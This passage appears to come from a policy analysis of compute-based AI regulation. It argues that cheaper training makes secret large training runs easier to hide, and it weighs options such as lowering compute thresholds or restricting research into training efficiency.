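Secrecy will become less expensive and exposure less likely as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year. By Rahman's estimates, the hardware cost would fall from $31 million to about $6 million and the number of sites from 34 to 7. The illustrative chance of exposure would drop from 7 to 1.4 per cent.

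Lawmakers could lower the limits every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into more efficient training, a step that they admit is controversial and that they would normally oppose.
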